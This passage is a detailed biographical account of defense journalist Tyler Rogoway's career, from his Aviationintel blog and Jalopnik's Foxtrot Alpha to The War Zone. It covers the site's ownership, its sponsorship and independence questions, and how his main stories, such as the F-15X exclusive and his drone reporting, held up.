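# Tyler Rogoway's career in defense journalism, from Foxtrot Alpha to The War Zone

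## From a personal blog to Foxtrot Alpha, 2011 to 2016

Tyler Rogoway is an American writer on military aviation and defense technology. He is editor-in-chief of The War Zone, a website about weapons, armed forces and the politics around them, and has run it since its launch in May 2016. (The site's official name became TWZ in May 2026.) He previously edited Foxtrot Alpha, the defense section of the car site Jalopnik, and before that wrote a personal blog, Aviationintel. His published accounts of his career include no military service or newspaper job.

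Much of the detailed reporting on American weapons comes from specialist trade publications such as *Defense News* and the *Jane's* titles, whose core readers build, buy or operate the equipment. Their articles follow contracts, budgets and test programs closely and assume that the reader knows the vocabulary. TWZ's biography of Rogoway describes the field he entered as one of "insider trade publications that were not accessible to larger audiences". Rogoway read *Jane's* as a child, according to the same page, and later wrote about the same subjects for people outside the industry.

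He also relied on open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public material such as photographs, satellite images, flight tracks, budgets and released records. An example from the blog's first months shows how photographs can help identify an aircraft without a leak. On May 1, 2011, US Navy SEALs raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One of their helicopters crashed, and they destroyed it before leaving, but part of the tail survived and photographs of it spread online. US officials twice declined to confirm the type, according to AINonline's *Secret Stealth Helped U.S. Accomplish bin Laden Raid* (2011), so Air & Space Forces Magazine worked from the pictures. The tail had flat, angled surfaces with no visible fasteners or seams, tailplanes that swept forward, and a six-bladed rotor in a saucer-shaped hub that might have reduced noise. It did not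 match any publicly acknowledged Black Hawk, or the Comanche, a stealth helicopter that the Army had canceled in 2004. Aviation Week's *Bin Laden Raid Leaves Stealth Helicopter Clues* concluded that it was probably a heavily modified Black Hawk with a shape that radar has trouble detecting.

### The route to Aviationintel

Most public information about Rogoway's early career comes from his 2014 Jalopnik post introducing Foxtrot Alpha, *Fighters And Tanks And Geopolitics, Oh My! Welcome To Foxtrot Alpha*. He traced his interest to a childhood visit to the Spruce Goose, Howard Hughes's enormous wooden flying boat, and to watching the 1991 Gulf War on CNN when he was about ten. He took up photography in high school and worked on the school's photo program for all four years. He then went to the University of Oregon, where, according to his current biography, he studied political science and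 history.

A few years after graduating, he sold his first business, which the post does not identify, and returned to photography, this time shooting aircraft with a digital camera. Within a year, he wrote, he was flying around for photo work and meeting service members from bases across the United States. He said his pictures had appeared at the Reagan Library and on the cover of a Breitling watch catalog, among other places. The photography probably helped his later writing, since it gave him military acquaintances and experience looking closely at aircraft before he had published any analysis.

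Rogoway has given two accounts of why he started his blog, Aviationintel. In the 2014 post, his brother, who worked in internet start-ups, kept telling him to write about defense, and after some foot-dragging he "decided to give it a shot". The biography at The War Zone dates the launch to early 2011 and presents it as an attempt to fill a gap, since writers at the time knew either the hardware or the diplomacy and "nobody was working to bridge the two". The two accounts can both be true, and he never intended the blog as a career, according to the biography. But the 2014 post's claim that "few outlets" gave readers the wide view is closer to the truth than "nobody". The Italian journalist David Cenciotti had launched his military aviation blog The Aviationist in 2006, according to Small Wars Journal, and the reporter David Axe had begun War Is Boring, later a prominent critic of the F-35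 fighter, in 2007.

### What the blog covered

Rogoway used Aviationintel to analyze complicated subjects at length and give his opinion of them. He told Jalopnik's readers that it "was not a news site." He thought readers wanted more detail about advanced weapons than short-form websites gave them, and he wanted to show whether and how separate programs fit into the military's larger plans. Because so much of the field was classified, part of the work was filling in missing information. The 2014 post never uses the phrase "open-source intelligence", although the biography now presents him as a pioneer in combining it with reporting. The trade press was already analyzing wreckage photographs in May 2011, so that claim is easier to accept for popular defense websites than for defense journalism as a whole.

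He named five subjects as his "calling card": uncrewed aircraft, secret programs, the bin Laden raid, the loss of an RQ-170 to Iran and, "especially", the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. Several of these overlapped. The RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealthy uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft built by Lockheed Martin. In May 2011, when the aircraft was still largely secret, AINonline reported that it might have been used in the raid.

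Seven months later, on December 4, 2011, Iran announced that it had shot down an RQ-170. On December 8 it showed an almost intact airframe on television, and the NATO command in Kabul admitted that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over western Afghanistan, as AINonline's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011) recounted. The affair suited Aviationintel well because it involved a secret aircraft, a few pictures and conflicting accounts from two governments.

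Michael Hastings (2012) quoted Rogoway on the incident in *The Rise of the Killer Drones*, a long investigation for *Rolling Stone*. Hastings described the aircraft leaving Shindand Air Base in Afghanistan and switching to a preprogrammed route, with pilots supervising from Nevada. One of its three data streams failed and began sending false information, and then the signal vanished. Hastings wrote that the Iranians might have broken the aircraft's encryption and flown it down themselves, or jammed its signal, or that the American operators might have made a mistake that triggered a landing. He then quoted "Ty Rogoway, a drone expert who runs an industry website called Aviation Intel". Rogoway argued that after a technical fault people panic and, in trying to fix it, do things they should not. "It was fishy from Day One," he added.

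So he leaned towards a malfunction that the crew had made worse, which would leave Iran with much less to take credit for. The state of the wreck fits this reasonably well, because an aircraft hit by a missile seldom ends up nearly undamaged. It does not rule out a hijacking, which would also have ended in a gentle landing. Hastings reported that a ten-week American investigation had left the cause unclear. Rogoway's explanation was an informed guess about how crews behave under pressure, and Hastings offered no evidence from him beyond the quotation.

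Writing in a national magazine, Hastings called Aviationintel an "industry website", although it was a personal commentary blog little more than a year old. In the same article he quoted Cenciotti as an "aviation historian". Reporters at general publications needed people who could explain uncrewed aircraft, and some of those who could were bloggers.

The F-35 was a different kind of subject because much about it was public and people argued loudly over what the information meant. The Pentagon had ordered three versions of the jet, for the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Navy, to replace several older types, and the program was late and over budget. Schroeder, a Navy information warfare officer, defended it in his essay *F-35 Fanboy Makes His Case*. He argued that the jet would cost less over its lifetime than all the aircraft it replaced plus the successors they would otherwise need,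 and that critics were judging an unfinished design against mature ones. He also complained that "even automotive and IT blogs have piled on". He named no site, so he may not have meant Foxtrot Alpha, but it was by then part of a car site, and the F-35 was Rogoway's signature subject.

### Foxtrot Alpha at Jalopnik

Gawker Media, a New York company that ran a network of irreverent blogs, had founded Jalopnik in 2004. Foxtrot Alpha, whose name spells "FA" in the military alphabet, was one of Jalopnik's subsites, which were sections with their own names and editors that ran on the main site's address and software. This gave a new writer a publishing system and readers from the main site from the first day, and it let the owner test a subject without paying for a new site.

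Foxtrot Alpha launched in the first half of 2014, though the exact day is uncertain. In an undated note above Rogoway's introduction, Jalopnik explained that the subsite was already running and that, with all the news from Ukraine, the staff had "sort of skipped the part where we introduce the site". Russia seized Crimea in February and March of that year, which suggests a spring launch. According to his War Zone biography, Rogoway spent two years with the company, and he left in April 2016, which also suggests spring.

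That biography names his recruiter as "Gizmodo Media Group", but the company was still called Gawker Media in 2014, and Adweek used that name when it reported his departure. It became Gizmodo Media Group only after Gawker's bankruptcy and sale in 2016, when Rogoway had already left. According to the biography, Foxtrot Alpha was one of dozens of subsites in an editorial expansion, and one of the few that lasted.

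Rogoway's promises to his new readers carried over much from the blog. He offered detailed analysis of military technology and operations in place of "repackaged news", and commentary that would be "unafraid and straight to the point". He also invited argument, saying that he read every comment and was "a fan of corrections", and asked for leads, pictures and story ideas by email. This was useful to a writer without the trade press's access to officials, since some readers would have flown or repaired the aircraft he was writing about.

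Two Foxtrot Alpha articles on the F-117 give an idea of the site's range, and both reached hobbyists well outside the defense business. The F-117 was the Air Force's first stealth attack jet, which it flew in secret from a remote Nevada airfield in the 1980s and formally retired in 2008. Rogoway's "Keeping Stealth Stealthy: The F-117's Secret Life At Tonopah Test Range Airport" is a history of the secret program, written after the Air Force had disclosed it. A member of a forum for Ferrari owners recommended it, in the thread *We Now Know Why The F-117 Is Still Flying*, for its unusual pictures and its account of how the program was run while it was secret. The other article used public images to examine what the Air Force was still doing with the jet. It had photographs of retired F-117s in storage and a video of one flying over the Nellis range, apparently after the fleet's retirement.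 In March 2016, a contributor to the thread *F-117's today* (2016), on a forum for enthusiasts of old military aircraft, cited it to settle a question about what had become of the fleet.

Foxtrot Alpha's total audience is harder to establish. The biography claims "millions of page views a month", but a single reader can account for dozens of those views. Rogoway's editor called it one of the most-read defense sites in the world. Both sources had an interest in the site's success, and neither gave a count of readers.

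That editor's tribute appeared in April 2016, when Rogoway left for Time Inc. Jalopnik's *Godspeed, Rogoway* begins, "Foxtrot Alpha should not have been a success," and the editor asked who would want a defense site on a car blog. The editor gave several reasons why it had worked and put Rogoway first by a wide margin, citing his sources, his eye for news, his capacity for work and his "hard-headedness". Service members and policy specialists read the site alongside hobbyists, the editor wrote, and other car publications had copied it poorly. Rogoway had also written a farewell, and the editor directed readers to it with a joke about his length: "Like any good Foxtrot Alpha post, I cut 600 words out of it". Farewell tributes tend to be generous rather than impartial, but the joke sounds like it comes from long experience, and it fits Rogoway's own view that his readers wanted detail.

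### The subsite without him

Jalopnik intended to keep Foxtrot Alpha going, though Rogoway's editor said on the day he left that the staff were still working out "what form it will take without Tyler". Some seven to nine months later, between the US election of November 2016 and the inauguration in January, a new editor who signed as Terrell introduced himself in Jalopnik's *Welcome Back To Foxtrot Alpha*. He called the subsite "inexplicably successful".

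Terrell had been a national political correspondent at the news outlet Fusion, held master's degrees in Russian and in journalism, and had lived in Eastern Europe as a Peace Corps volunteer and a Fulbright scholar. He promised to continue the in-depth technology coverage, but his specialties were American and Russian politics, above all Ukraine, and he told readers to expect a great deal about Russia. He wrote that he was interested in how hardware works but "just as driven to bring human faces to the stories I report". Terrell's reporting started with leaders and the people affected by their decisions, while Rogoway had started with the hardware and then considered policy, because he believed that what a country buys reveals what it intends.

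Foxtrot Alpha kept its name, web address and host site's readers after Rogoway left, but its distinctive approach changed with the editor. That supports the view that the subsite had been largely his work. The evidence is limited, however, because Gawker Media went into bankruptcy and changed owners during the same months, which might have made it slow to replace anybody. Rogoway had taken his approach to his new employer, where his biography describes The War Zone as a "better-resourced evolution of Foxtrot Alpha".

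## How The War Zone was built, owned and paid for

Time Inc. (2016) announced on April 6 that Rogoway would cover aviation and defense for The Drive, a car site the magazine publisher had launched the previous September. The announcement did not mention a separate defense site. The War Zone went live on The Drive on May 4, 2016, according to Rogoway's tenth-anniversary *Letter From The Editor* in TWZ.

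Time Inc. wanted military coverage on a car site because it was looking for new readers. The Drive belonged to The Foundry, the company's incubator for new brands. Matt Bean, the executive in charge of Time Inc.'s car titles, said the editorial staff's job was to "identify new audiences and grow along with them". He could think of no subject developing faster than Rogoway's, and he wanted to build around Rogoway. Time Inc. also had a model in Foxtrot Alpha, which had already drawn defense readers to a rival car site.

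In *Bon Voyage to The War Zone, Now an Independent Site*, Cheromcha (2024), The Drive's editor, called the pairing of The Drive and The War Zone a "shotgun marriage" that had made more sense to "our (now dead) puppet masters". He put off telling the full story.

At first Rogoway wrote every article himself. Joseph Trevithick, previously an associate editor at War Is Boring, joined in early 2017, according to TWZ's *The Team*. He was deputy editor by May 2021.

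### From Time Inc. to Recurrent

Time Inc. kept The War Zone for less than two years. In November 2017 Meredith, an Iowa publisher of lifestyle magazines, agreed to buy Time Inc. for $1.84 billion with backing from the billionaires Charles and David Koch (Fortune, *Meredith Is Buying Time Inc. for $1.8 Billion*, 2017). The deal closed on January 31, 2018 (MediaPost, *Meredith Corp. Sells Time Inc. UK to Private-Equity Firm*), and Meredith then began selling the titles it did not want. It agreed to sell *Time* for $190 million and *Fortune* for $150 million. By December it had also sold The Drive to a private equity firm (Roush, *Meredith sells The Drive, seeks $10-$15 million for Money*, 2018).

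Flash Equity, later known as North Equity, bought The Drive as its first acquisition. Its chief executive, Andrew Perlman, told Donnelly in *Andrew Perlman Talks About the Growth of Recurrent* that a friend who wrote for The Drive had told him it was for sale. Perlman liked cars, and he thought good digital publications with loyal readers were available because investors had lost interest in the sector. The War Zone came with the purchase, although he said he had always been looking at military titles too. The sale announcement, citybizlist's *The Drive Acquired by Flash Equity*, covered The War Zone in one paragraph near the end.

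Time Inc.'s sales staff had given The Drive little attention. Mike Spinelli, who ran North Equity's car titles, said in Digiday's *'Valuations had shifted'* that it had been "more like an add-on to larger ad deals". Within two years of the sale, The Drive's full-time staff grew from about ten to nearly thirty. North Equity also bought Task & Purpose, a site for service members and veterans, in 2020. Rogoway wrote in TWZ's *Letter From The Editor* of May 2021 that he was leading the growth of the company's military publications as its "Military Vertical Strategy Lead". He described the years since Trevithick's arrival as an "immense corporate rollercoaster ride".

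In June 2021 North Equity moved its titles into a new operating business, Recurrent Ventures, which it continued to back, according to MediaPost's *'Popular Science' Owner North Equity Sets Up Recurrent Ventures To Expand Digital*. By September 2022 Recurrent had acquired more than two dozen small media companies, according to Axios' *Recurrent Ventures acquires Dwell* (2022). Perlman later put the number of deals at 16, some of which included several titles.

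After that the company began to shrink. It sold the food magazine *Saveur* and the outdoor magazine *Field & Stream*, and on May 1, 2026, *Ziff Davis Acquires Business of Home, Domino, Dwell, and Popular Science* (Debenedetti, 2026) announced the sale of four more titles. Ziff Davis owns CNET and Mashable. The companies did not disclose the price, according to *Dwell, Domino And Business Of Home Acquired By Ziff Davis* (Chowdhry, 2026). The summary of Adweek's *How Recurrent Ventures Rebuilt Itself* (2026) said the company had "sold off half of its identity" to concentrate on the military and cars. Three days after the sale, Recurrent still listed some other titles, including BobVila.com and *Outdoor Life*.

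The War Zone joined the company in 2018 as an extra with a car site. By its tenth anniversary, it was the lead defense title in one of Recurrent's two main businesses. That probably gave Rogoway more influence inside the company, but it also made the company more reliant on advertisers who want to reach military readers.

### A new address in 2024

The War Zone ran at The Drive's web address until January 30, 2024, when it moved to twz.com. Cheromcha gave three reasons for the move. The mix of cars and weapons had been a "tough sell" to advertisers, so neither site had earned as much as it could from more than five years of growth, which left less money to reinvest. Google had not given either site's stories "the proper exposure" to new readers while they shared a domain. The software also had to serve two publications with different needs, which made technical upgrades "nigh impossible".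 Rogoway's team wrote the text in their section but had almost no control over how it looked.

Rogoway made the same complaint in TWZ's *Letter From The Editor* on the move, calling the old section "a backwater to an automotive site". The new site had its own menus, which by 2026 let readers browse by subjects as narrow as destroyers or nuclear command and control. Old links redirected to the new address, and commenters kept their accounts.

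Recurrent paid for The War Zone's new site and kept ownership, so what Cheromcha's headline called "an independent site" was independent only of The Drive. Hebert (2024), writing for the company in *Leading defense news outlet, The War Zone, relaunches as TWZ.com*, described it as both a "fully standalone media brand" and "owned and operated by Recurrent".

It is hard to tell how much the move helped. Neither editor published revenue or search figures from before and after it, and Recurrent's audience figure was about eight million a month both at the relaunch and in May 2026. Rogoway says about half the readership goes straight to the homepage, so better placement on Google could affect only part of it. The clearest gain was in advertising. The site could now offer sponsors a purely defense audience, and it had a sponsor from the first day.

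### Five people and three articles a day

The War Zone had published nearly 11,000 articles by May 2026, or about three a day for ten years. Rogoway wrote that it did so with an editorial team of five. The masthead in November 2026 also had five names: Rogoway, Trevithick, the senior staff writer Howard Altman, the staff writer Thomas Newdick and the social media editor Kyle Gunn. Altman had been senior managing editor of *Military Times*, and Newdick had edited the magazine *AirForces Monthly* before joining in 2020. Gunn, a former Marine, arrived in 2021. Outside contributors also write for the site.

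Rogoway also wrote that he had edited every article "aside from maybe a dozen". Nobody outside the staff can check this, and "edited" could mean anything from a rewrite to a quick reading. Taken literally, it means he edited three articles a day, including weekends, on top of his own writing. In 2021 he credited Trevithick with supporting "virtually every piece of content we publish", and in 2026 he wrote that colleagues worked on nearly every article, even those with a single byline. Still, few publications of this size route so much of their work through one person. A site like this can change a lot when that person leaves, as Foxtrot Alpha did at Jalopnik.

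The staff has grown more slowly than Rogoway hoped. In 2021 he was about to hire a managing editor, but the masthead did not include that post five years later. In May 2026 he announced that Ian Ellis-Jones had joined as head of audience development and that Jamie Hunter would lead a push into video. He also wanted to hire "a couple key individuals" in addition. The November masthead listed neither Ellis-Jones nor Hunter, so it may understate the number of people involved.

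Rogoway also changed the site's name at the anniversary. Staff and readers had long called it "TWZ", and that became the only name the site used for itself.

The video plans were more ambitious and had taken longer. Rogoway had promised a YouTube channel at the 2024 move. Perlman wanted more video across the company because publishers were getting fewer readers from social networks and less room on Google's results pages. YouTube could also bring in money from the platform, sponsors and merchandise. By May 2026 The War Zone had two series. In Special Access, its staff visit military units and manufacturers to see equipment and meet the people who build and use it, while Showtime features interviews at industry exhibitions. Rogoway wrote in May that Hunter had already made some Special Access installments. But he announced the "first official episode" only on August 11, in *What Do You Want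 From TWZ?* (Rogoway, 2026), so the earlier videos were presumably trials.

The third change was a subscription, which Rogoway said in May would start "very soon". It would begin as a supporter tier for readers who wanted to help fund the site and see fewer advertisements. Articles would stay free "for the foreseeable future". He did not mention the tier in his August message to readers, and in late September the site's main menu linked to its newsletter and merchandise shop but not to a subscription. The tier may have started without a menu link.

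The subscription matters because it would bring in money from outside the defense industry. Supporters could still see one advertisement per article, but only from the site's "direct sponsors", meaning companies that buy space from The War Zone's own sales team. Many of those are likely to be defense companies.

### Sponsors and editorial independence

The launch sponsor in 2024 was General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, a major American manufacturer of uncrewed aircraft. The War Zone covers such aircraft closely, and Rogoway had written about them since his time at Aviationintel. He introduced the sponsor himself in his letter to readers, calling General Atomics "leaders in the uncrewed aircraft space," his own staff leaders in writing about it, and the pairing "a great match." Neither he nor Recurrent said how much the company had paid or how long the sponsorship would last.

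A publication that takes money from a company it covers has a conflict of interest even if nobody asks for a favorable article, because writers who know who the sponsor is may soften a criticism or choose a different subject. Specialist publications often face this problem because the companies most eager to reach their readers are the ones they write about. Perlman told Donnelly that Recurrent chose its subjects partly because they came with such advertisers, and he cited the military titles in particular.

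TWZ's *Editorial Standards*, revised in March 2026, address part of the problem. They promise that editorial and business operations are "strictly separated" and that the editorial team alone decides what to cover. Staff label sponsored content and produce it outside the newsroom, and they tell readers if a company pays for any part of a reporting trip. But the standards don't promise to tell readers when the subject of an ordinary news article is a current or former sponsor, which is the situation the General Atomics deal created.

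In May 2026, Rogoway similarly wrote that editorial "lives in a separate universe from our ad team", though it has always been able to veto anything the sales team wants to run. The veto protects readers from bad advertising and suggests that the newsroom has real power within the company. It also means that the editors deal with sponsors' material and know who is paying, so the separation is less complete than Rogoway's phrase implies.

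Recurrent's management structure also combines editorial and business responsibilities. Perlman said that one general manager oversees all of its military titles, and that throughout the company the content staff answer to their general manager, who is also responsible for profit and loss. In many cases the same person runs the plan for selling advertising directly to companies. Many publishers work this way, and it does not show that anyone has interfered with an article. Rogoway praised Recurrent's managers for staying out of the newsroom, writing that they had been there when needed and "absent when they are not". This is weak evidence by itself because he was thanking his employer in public, but the site has survived several changes of ownership with the same editor, which gives it some support. Other military publications have fared worse. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The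 vanquishing of Military.com*, former staff members said that a new owner had dealt "a death blow" to the publication.

The site's articles are a more direct test. In 2026 General Atomics was competing with the startup Anduril for Air Force orders for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics had built the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril the YFQ-44A Fury. The Air Force had ordered both into production, so any defense site would have covered them.

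On November 30, Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the General Atomics jet had launched an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay. He called the bay potentially "a very large selling point" because an aircraft that carries its missiles inside is harder for radar to detect, which he wrote could make "the difference between life and death" in combat. Fury has no bay and carries its weapons under the wings.

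The praise is warm, but the technical argument for it is sound, and Rogoway included facts that General Atomics might have preferred to leave out. He reported that Fury had fired its first missile almost six months earlier, that Turkish and Australian drones had made similar shots, and that much about both American designs was still unknown. The caption under the main photograph even gave the General Atomics aircraft its rival's designation. That is an understandable mistake at three articles a day, but a sponsor would be unlikely to want it.

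Rogoway's article did not mention that a YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after takeoff on April 6. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), from the manufacturer, General Atomics, acknowledges that the aircraft was a total loss and attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation. Flight tests had stopped until a safety review was complete. The War Zone may well have covered the accident when it happened, and a short news article about a missile test does not have to recount the whole program. But Rogoway wrote that testing was "progressing quickly", and a reader who knew about the crash would have understood that differently.

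The site also covers General Atomics' competitors. In October, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reported the first flight of one competitor's candidate for later orders. This handful of articles contains no clear sign that General Atomics bought better treatment, though it can't rule out subtler favoritism, such as nobody proposing a critical investigation. The stronger criticism is that Rogoway's November article didn't disclose the 2024 sponsorship. Some editors would consider a note unnecessary after almost three years, but it would have taken a single sentence, and the article was about a former sponsor's selling point.

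## How Rogoway reports, and how his main stories held up

Rogoway explained the premise behind his work in 2014, in the Jalopnik post that introduced Foxtrot Alpha. He thought foreign-policy specialists focused too much on leaders' speeches and personalities, and on models that treat governments as rational players in a game. He accepted that these were useful, but believed that the weapons a country had or was developing were among the most accurate guides to its ambitions and fears. Nobody can see inside a leader's head, and leaders can easily say things they don't mean, but weapons are "piggy-bank-shatteringly expensive". He reasoned that a government that pays for a nuclear weapon or a stealth fighter has therefore shown what it is planning for.

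The main weakness of this argument is that governments also buy weapons for reasons unrelated to strategy, so purchases are better evidence of what a military will be able to do than of why its government bought the weapons. Legislators want to protect jobs, each armed service wants to protect its budget and traditions, and some weapons are mostly for show. Rogoway himself described such motives in his articles. In 2016 he suspected that fighter pilots and the F-35 program had kept the Air Force from buying a better kind of aircraft, and in 2018 he attributed the Navy's fighter orders partly to the Trump administration's wish to spread contracts among manufacturers.

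### Public evidence and satellite images

Much of The War Zone's reporting starts with open-source intelligence. The staff also file freedom-of-information requests, question officials and consult unnamed sources. Rogoway wrote in the site's anniversary letter that the team had to combine "massive amounts of info" in very little time, which was "far harder than it looks".

Readers send in material too. In August 2022 several emailed about a dark shape in a blurry satellite picture of Area 51, the secret Air Force test base in Nevada. In The War Zone's *Does This Area 51 Image Show A Secret Aircraft*, Rogoway credited the online forum where he thought someone had first noticed it. He compared the shape with the 75-foot taxiway beneath it and asked an independent image analyst for an opinion. He told readers that it might be an aircraft but that he could not rule out a shadow.

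The site can also order new satellite pictures. Companies such as Planet Labs sell existing images, but a customer can also "task" a satellite, which means having the company photograph a chosen location on a coming pass. Satellite companies are in principle open to such requests from journalists, according to GIJN, a network for investigative reporters. Bellingcat (2021), a group that investigates from public sources, wrote that it could get a picture of anywhere on Earth within a few days through its Planet subscription. The resolution was 50 centimeters, fine enough to make out individual aircraft at a base that reporters cannot visit.

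According to his TWZ biography, Rogoway made The War Zone "the first media outlet ever" that could task a satellite on demand. The site was clearly early, but whether it was first is unproven. He doesn't give a date or name the supplier. The most likely supplier is Planet Labs, because by March 2020 The War Zone was publishing images it had obtained "exclusively" from the company. Those images may have come from the company's archive, though, so they don't prove that the site could task a satellite by then. Bellingcat announced its own tasking subscription on September 21, 2021, so Rogoway's claim holds only if his site could task a satellite before Bellingcat could. Larger news organizations may also have ordered single images without announcing it.

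Such pictures can add to what the Navy discloses, as one did for the submarine USS *Connecticut*. The submarine struck something underwater on October 2, 2021, and went to Guam for inspection while the Navy said very little, as Rogoway recounted in The War Zone's *This Is Our First Look At The USS Connecticut*. On October 22 he published a Planet Labs satellite image of it in port, which Minnie Chan of the *South China Morning Post* described as the first publicly available picture of the submarine. The War Zone judged from the image that the sail, the tower on top of the hull, had probably escaped serious damage, and a later Navy photograph showed no obvious damage there. The War Zone wrote only that it had "obtained" the image, so it may have bought a picture that Planet already had.

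Reporters who depend on these companies can also lose access to their imagery. Columbia Journalism Review reported that in 2026, during the conflict in Iran, Planet withheld imagery of the region at the US government's request. This left journalists with less to work from when Iran had blocked most Western media.

### The missing combat drones

In June 2016, a month after The War Zone launched, Rogoway published *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles* on the site. An unmanned combat air vehicle is a stealthy uncrewed jet about the size of a fighter, designed to bomb heavily defended targets. Rogoway argued that the Air Force either had a small secret fleet of them or had neglected the technology. He thought the country was worse off either way.

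He began with Boeing's X-45A, two of which flew in tests from 2002. On the program's 50th flight, the pair were operating largely on their own when a simulated enemy radar switched on. Their software compared each aircraft's position, weapons and fuel, and one turned to attack while asking the ground operator for permission. The operator approved, and the aircraft destroyed the simulated target with guided bombs. In 2006, about a year after the pair began flying mock combat missions, the Air Force left the joint program meant to lead to a production aircraft.

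Rogoway also pointed to the timing of several events. In 2007 observers saw the RQ-170, the stealthy reconnaissance drone he had covered at Aviationintel, at an airfield in Afghanistan. The Air Force retired its F-117 stealth attack jets in 2008 without an obvious successor and, he noted, without complaining. It canceled another drone program, the MQ-X, in 2012. Rogoway thought it "pretty absurd" to think that nobody had at least tested an armed relative of the RQ-170.

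This evidence is circumstantial, and the public silence is consistent with both of his explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. The article seems to have attracted little news coverage. Two years later the aerospace consultancy Teal Group (2018) suspected something similar, calling it "unbelievable" that the Air Force had simply lost interest, but it was also inferring this from the silence. The Air Force has not publicly acknowledged a secret UCAV fleet.

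The Air Force has since openly ordered the two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which bear out Rogoway's view that uncrewed combat aircraft were practical. But they will work with crewed fighters, an arrangement he called "tethering" in 2016. He considered it useful but "no replacement for an autonomous swarm", a large group of aircraft that share sensor data and coordinate their own attacks.

Rogoway argued for swarms partly because they would save money. He cited estimates that the Air Force could buy four or even six UCAVs for the price of one advanced stealth fighter. The UCAVs would fly much farther, and most could stay in hangars until a war because they had no pilots to train. These savings were speculative because no air force had yet operated such a fleet.

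He also wanted the aircraft to be able to choose targets without human approval. He argued that waiting for approval would slow a swarm and that two-way communications might expose it to detection or jamming. Planners would mark out the area where the swarm could fire freely, and its software would compare sensor data with stored models of valid targets. He conceded that this might sound callous, but said that in a war with a major power, an accidental strike on the wrong target would be "the last thing we will be worrying about".

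Rogoway compared this with cruise missiles, which already fly to their targets without human control. The comparison works for a fixed target that a person has already selected. It is weaker for a swarm that hunts for new targets, because the software then makes the choice that people make before launching a cruise missile. Rogoway was aware of the difference and described several levels of autonomy, but he treated mistakes as an acceptable tradeoff and said little about civilians or friendly troops who might be nearby.

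By 2018 Rogoway was giving crewed aircraft a larger role. He wanted the Air Force to have stealth fighters, longer-ranged stealthy unmanned combat aircraft (UCAVs), and conventional jets that could carry many weapons and whose crews would direct the UCAVs. He suggested this in his best-known exclusive.

### The F-15X

In July 2018, Defense One's *New Details About the F-15X* described a new version of the F-15 fighter that Boeing was "pitching" to the Air Force. The service had not bought a new F-15 since 2002 (Rogoway gave the year as 2001). Industry analyst Richard Aboulafia called the idea "unlikely but not inconceivable".

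Rogoway's *Exclusive: Unmasking The F-15X, Boeing's F-15C/D Eagle Replacement Fighter* followed in The War Zone on July 25. He opened by crediting the earlier report but said it had the origin backwards. According to his unnamed sources, the Air Force had approached Boeing and Lockheed Martin more than a year and a half earlier. It wanted a cheap, low-risk jet to replace its roughly 235 aging F-15Cs and F-15Ds without disturbing the F-35 program. The F-15X would have one seat, carry up to 22 air-to-air missiles and last for 20,000 flight hours. Boeing would offer it at a fixed price well below the F-35A's $95 million.

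Both articles put the cost of flying the plane at about $27,000 an hour, which suggests the reporters had a source or document in common. Rogoway's sources probably included people who wanted the sale to happen, and some of his sentences sound like theirs. For instance, he assured readers that because the F-15 was so familiar, the hourly figure was "not some optimistic guess".

Other publications picked up the story. Keller repeated the fixed-price claim in *The F-15X jet fighter*, written for *Military & Aerospace Electronics*. In December, DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, republished Rogoway's text as *Unmasking the F-15X, Boeing's F-15C/D Eagle Replacement Fighter* (2018).

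His central claim proved correct. In July 2020, the Pentagon gave Boeing a first contract worth about $1.2 billion (Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. defense budget plans emergency purchase of F-15EX Eagle II fighters*). The Air Force called the jet the F-15EX and bought it to replace the older F-15s, as Rogoway had reported. The first one flew in February 2021, and the Air Force received it in March (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15EX Eagle II*).

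Some of the details turned out differently. The Air Force briefly considered a single-seat version but chose a two-seat one, according to sponsored content about Boeing's jet in The War Zone. In 2026 the F-15EX carried up to 12 AIM-120 air-to-air missiles, and a load of about 22 was still a future possibility. The fiscal 2027 budget request sought 24 jets for $3 billion, or $125 million each. That total may cover more than the bare aircraft, and prices have risen since 2018, so it doesn't refute the original figure, but it doesn't support the idea that the jet is a bargain either.

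Rogoway had also written that the F-15X would not affect the F-15E, the older two-seat attack version. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that the Air Force wanted 267 F-15EXs, up from 129, partly to start replacing F-15Es. About 25 F-15EXs were then in service and more than 100 were under contract (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Doubles Planned F-15EX Fleet to 267 Fighters*). The planned fleet had fallen as low as 80 in 2023, and Congress still had to approve the money for the increase.

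Rogoway's contribution on the F-15EX was his account of what the Air Force wanted the jet for, which was more useful than the news that it existed. Newdick (2026), in *F-15EX Buy Was Just Doubled By The USAF, Which Makes Perfect Sense*, wrote that The War Zone was the first to report the aircraft's existence, but the opening paragraph of Rogoway's 2018 article contradicts this.

### Drones reported as UFOs

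The third article, *Adversary Drones Are Spying On The U.S.*, is much more contentious. Rogoway published it in The War Zone in mid-April 2021 under his own name and thanked the colleagues whose reporting he used. He argued that many recent military UFO reports described drones and balloons that Russia or China had sent to record American radar and radio signals.

Rogoway had good evidence that real objects were behind the sightings. The site had acquired Navy safety reports from the 2010s in which pilots off the East Coast described missile-like jet drones, balloon-like objects, and multi-rotor drones hovering at high altitude far out to sea. Official investigations had not explained these sightings. In the summer of 2019, objects that Rogoway took to be small fixed-wing drones harassed Navy destroyers on several nights, less than 100 miles from Los Angeles. Other records showed drone incursions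 at American nuclear plants and near a missile-defense battery on Guam. Some pilots had reported a "cube inside a sphere", and the site found a 1945 patent for a radar-reflecting balloon that matched this description.

Rogoway inferred Russian or Chinese involvement from motive and opportunity. Ships and aircraft use their most advanced radars in the training areas off both U.S. coasts, and a nearby drone could record the signals, which would help an enemy learn to jam them. The CIA had done something similar in the early 1960s, when it released balloons from a submarine off Cuba and created false aircraft on Soviet-made radars to learn how sensitive the radars were. Rogoway thought Russia or China could do this from a submarine or an ordinary cargo ship. He suspected those two countries partly because civilians were unlikely to fly such aircraft so far offshore and he didn't believe the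 flights were American tests.

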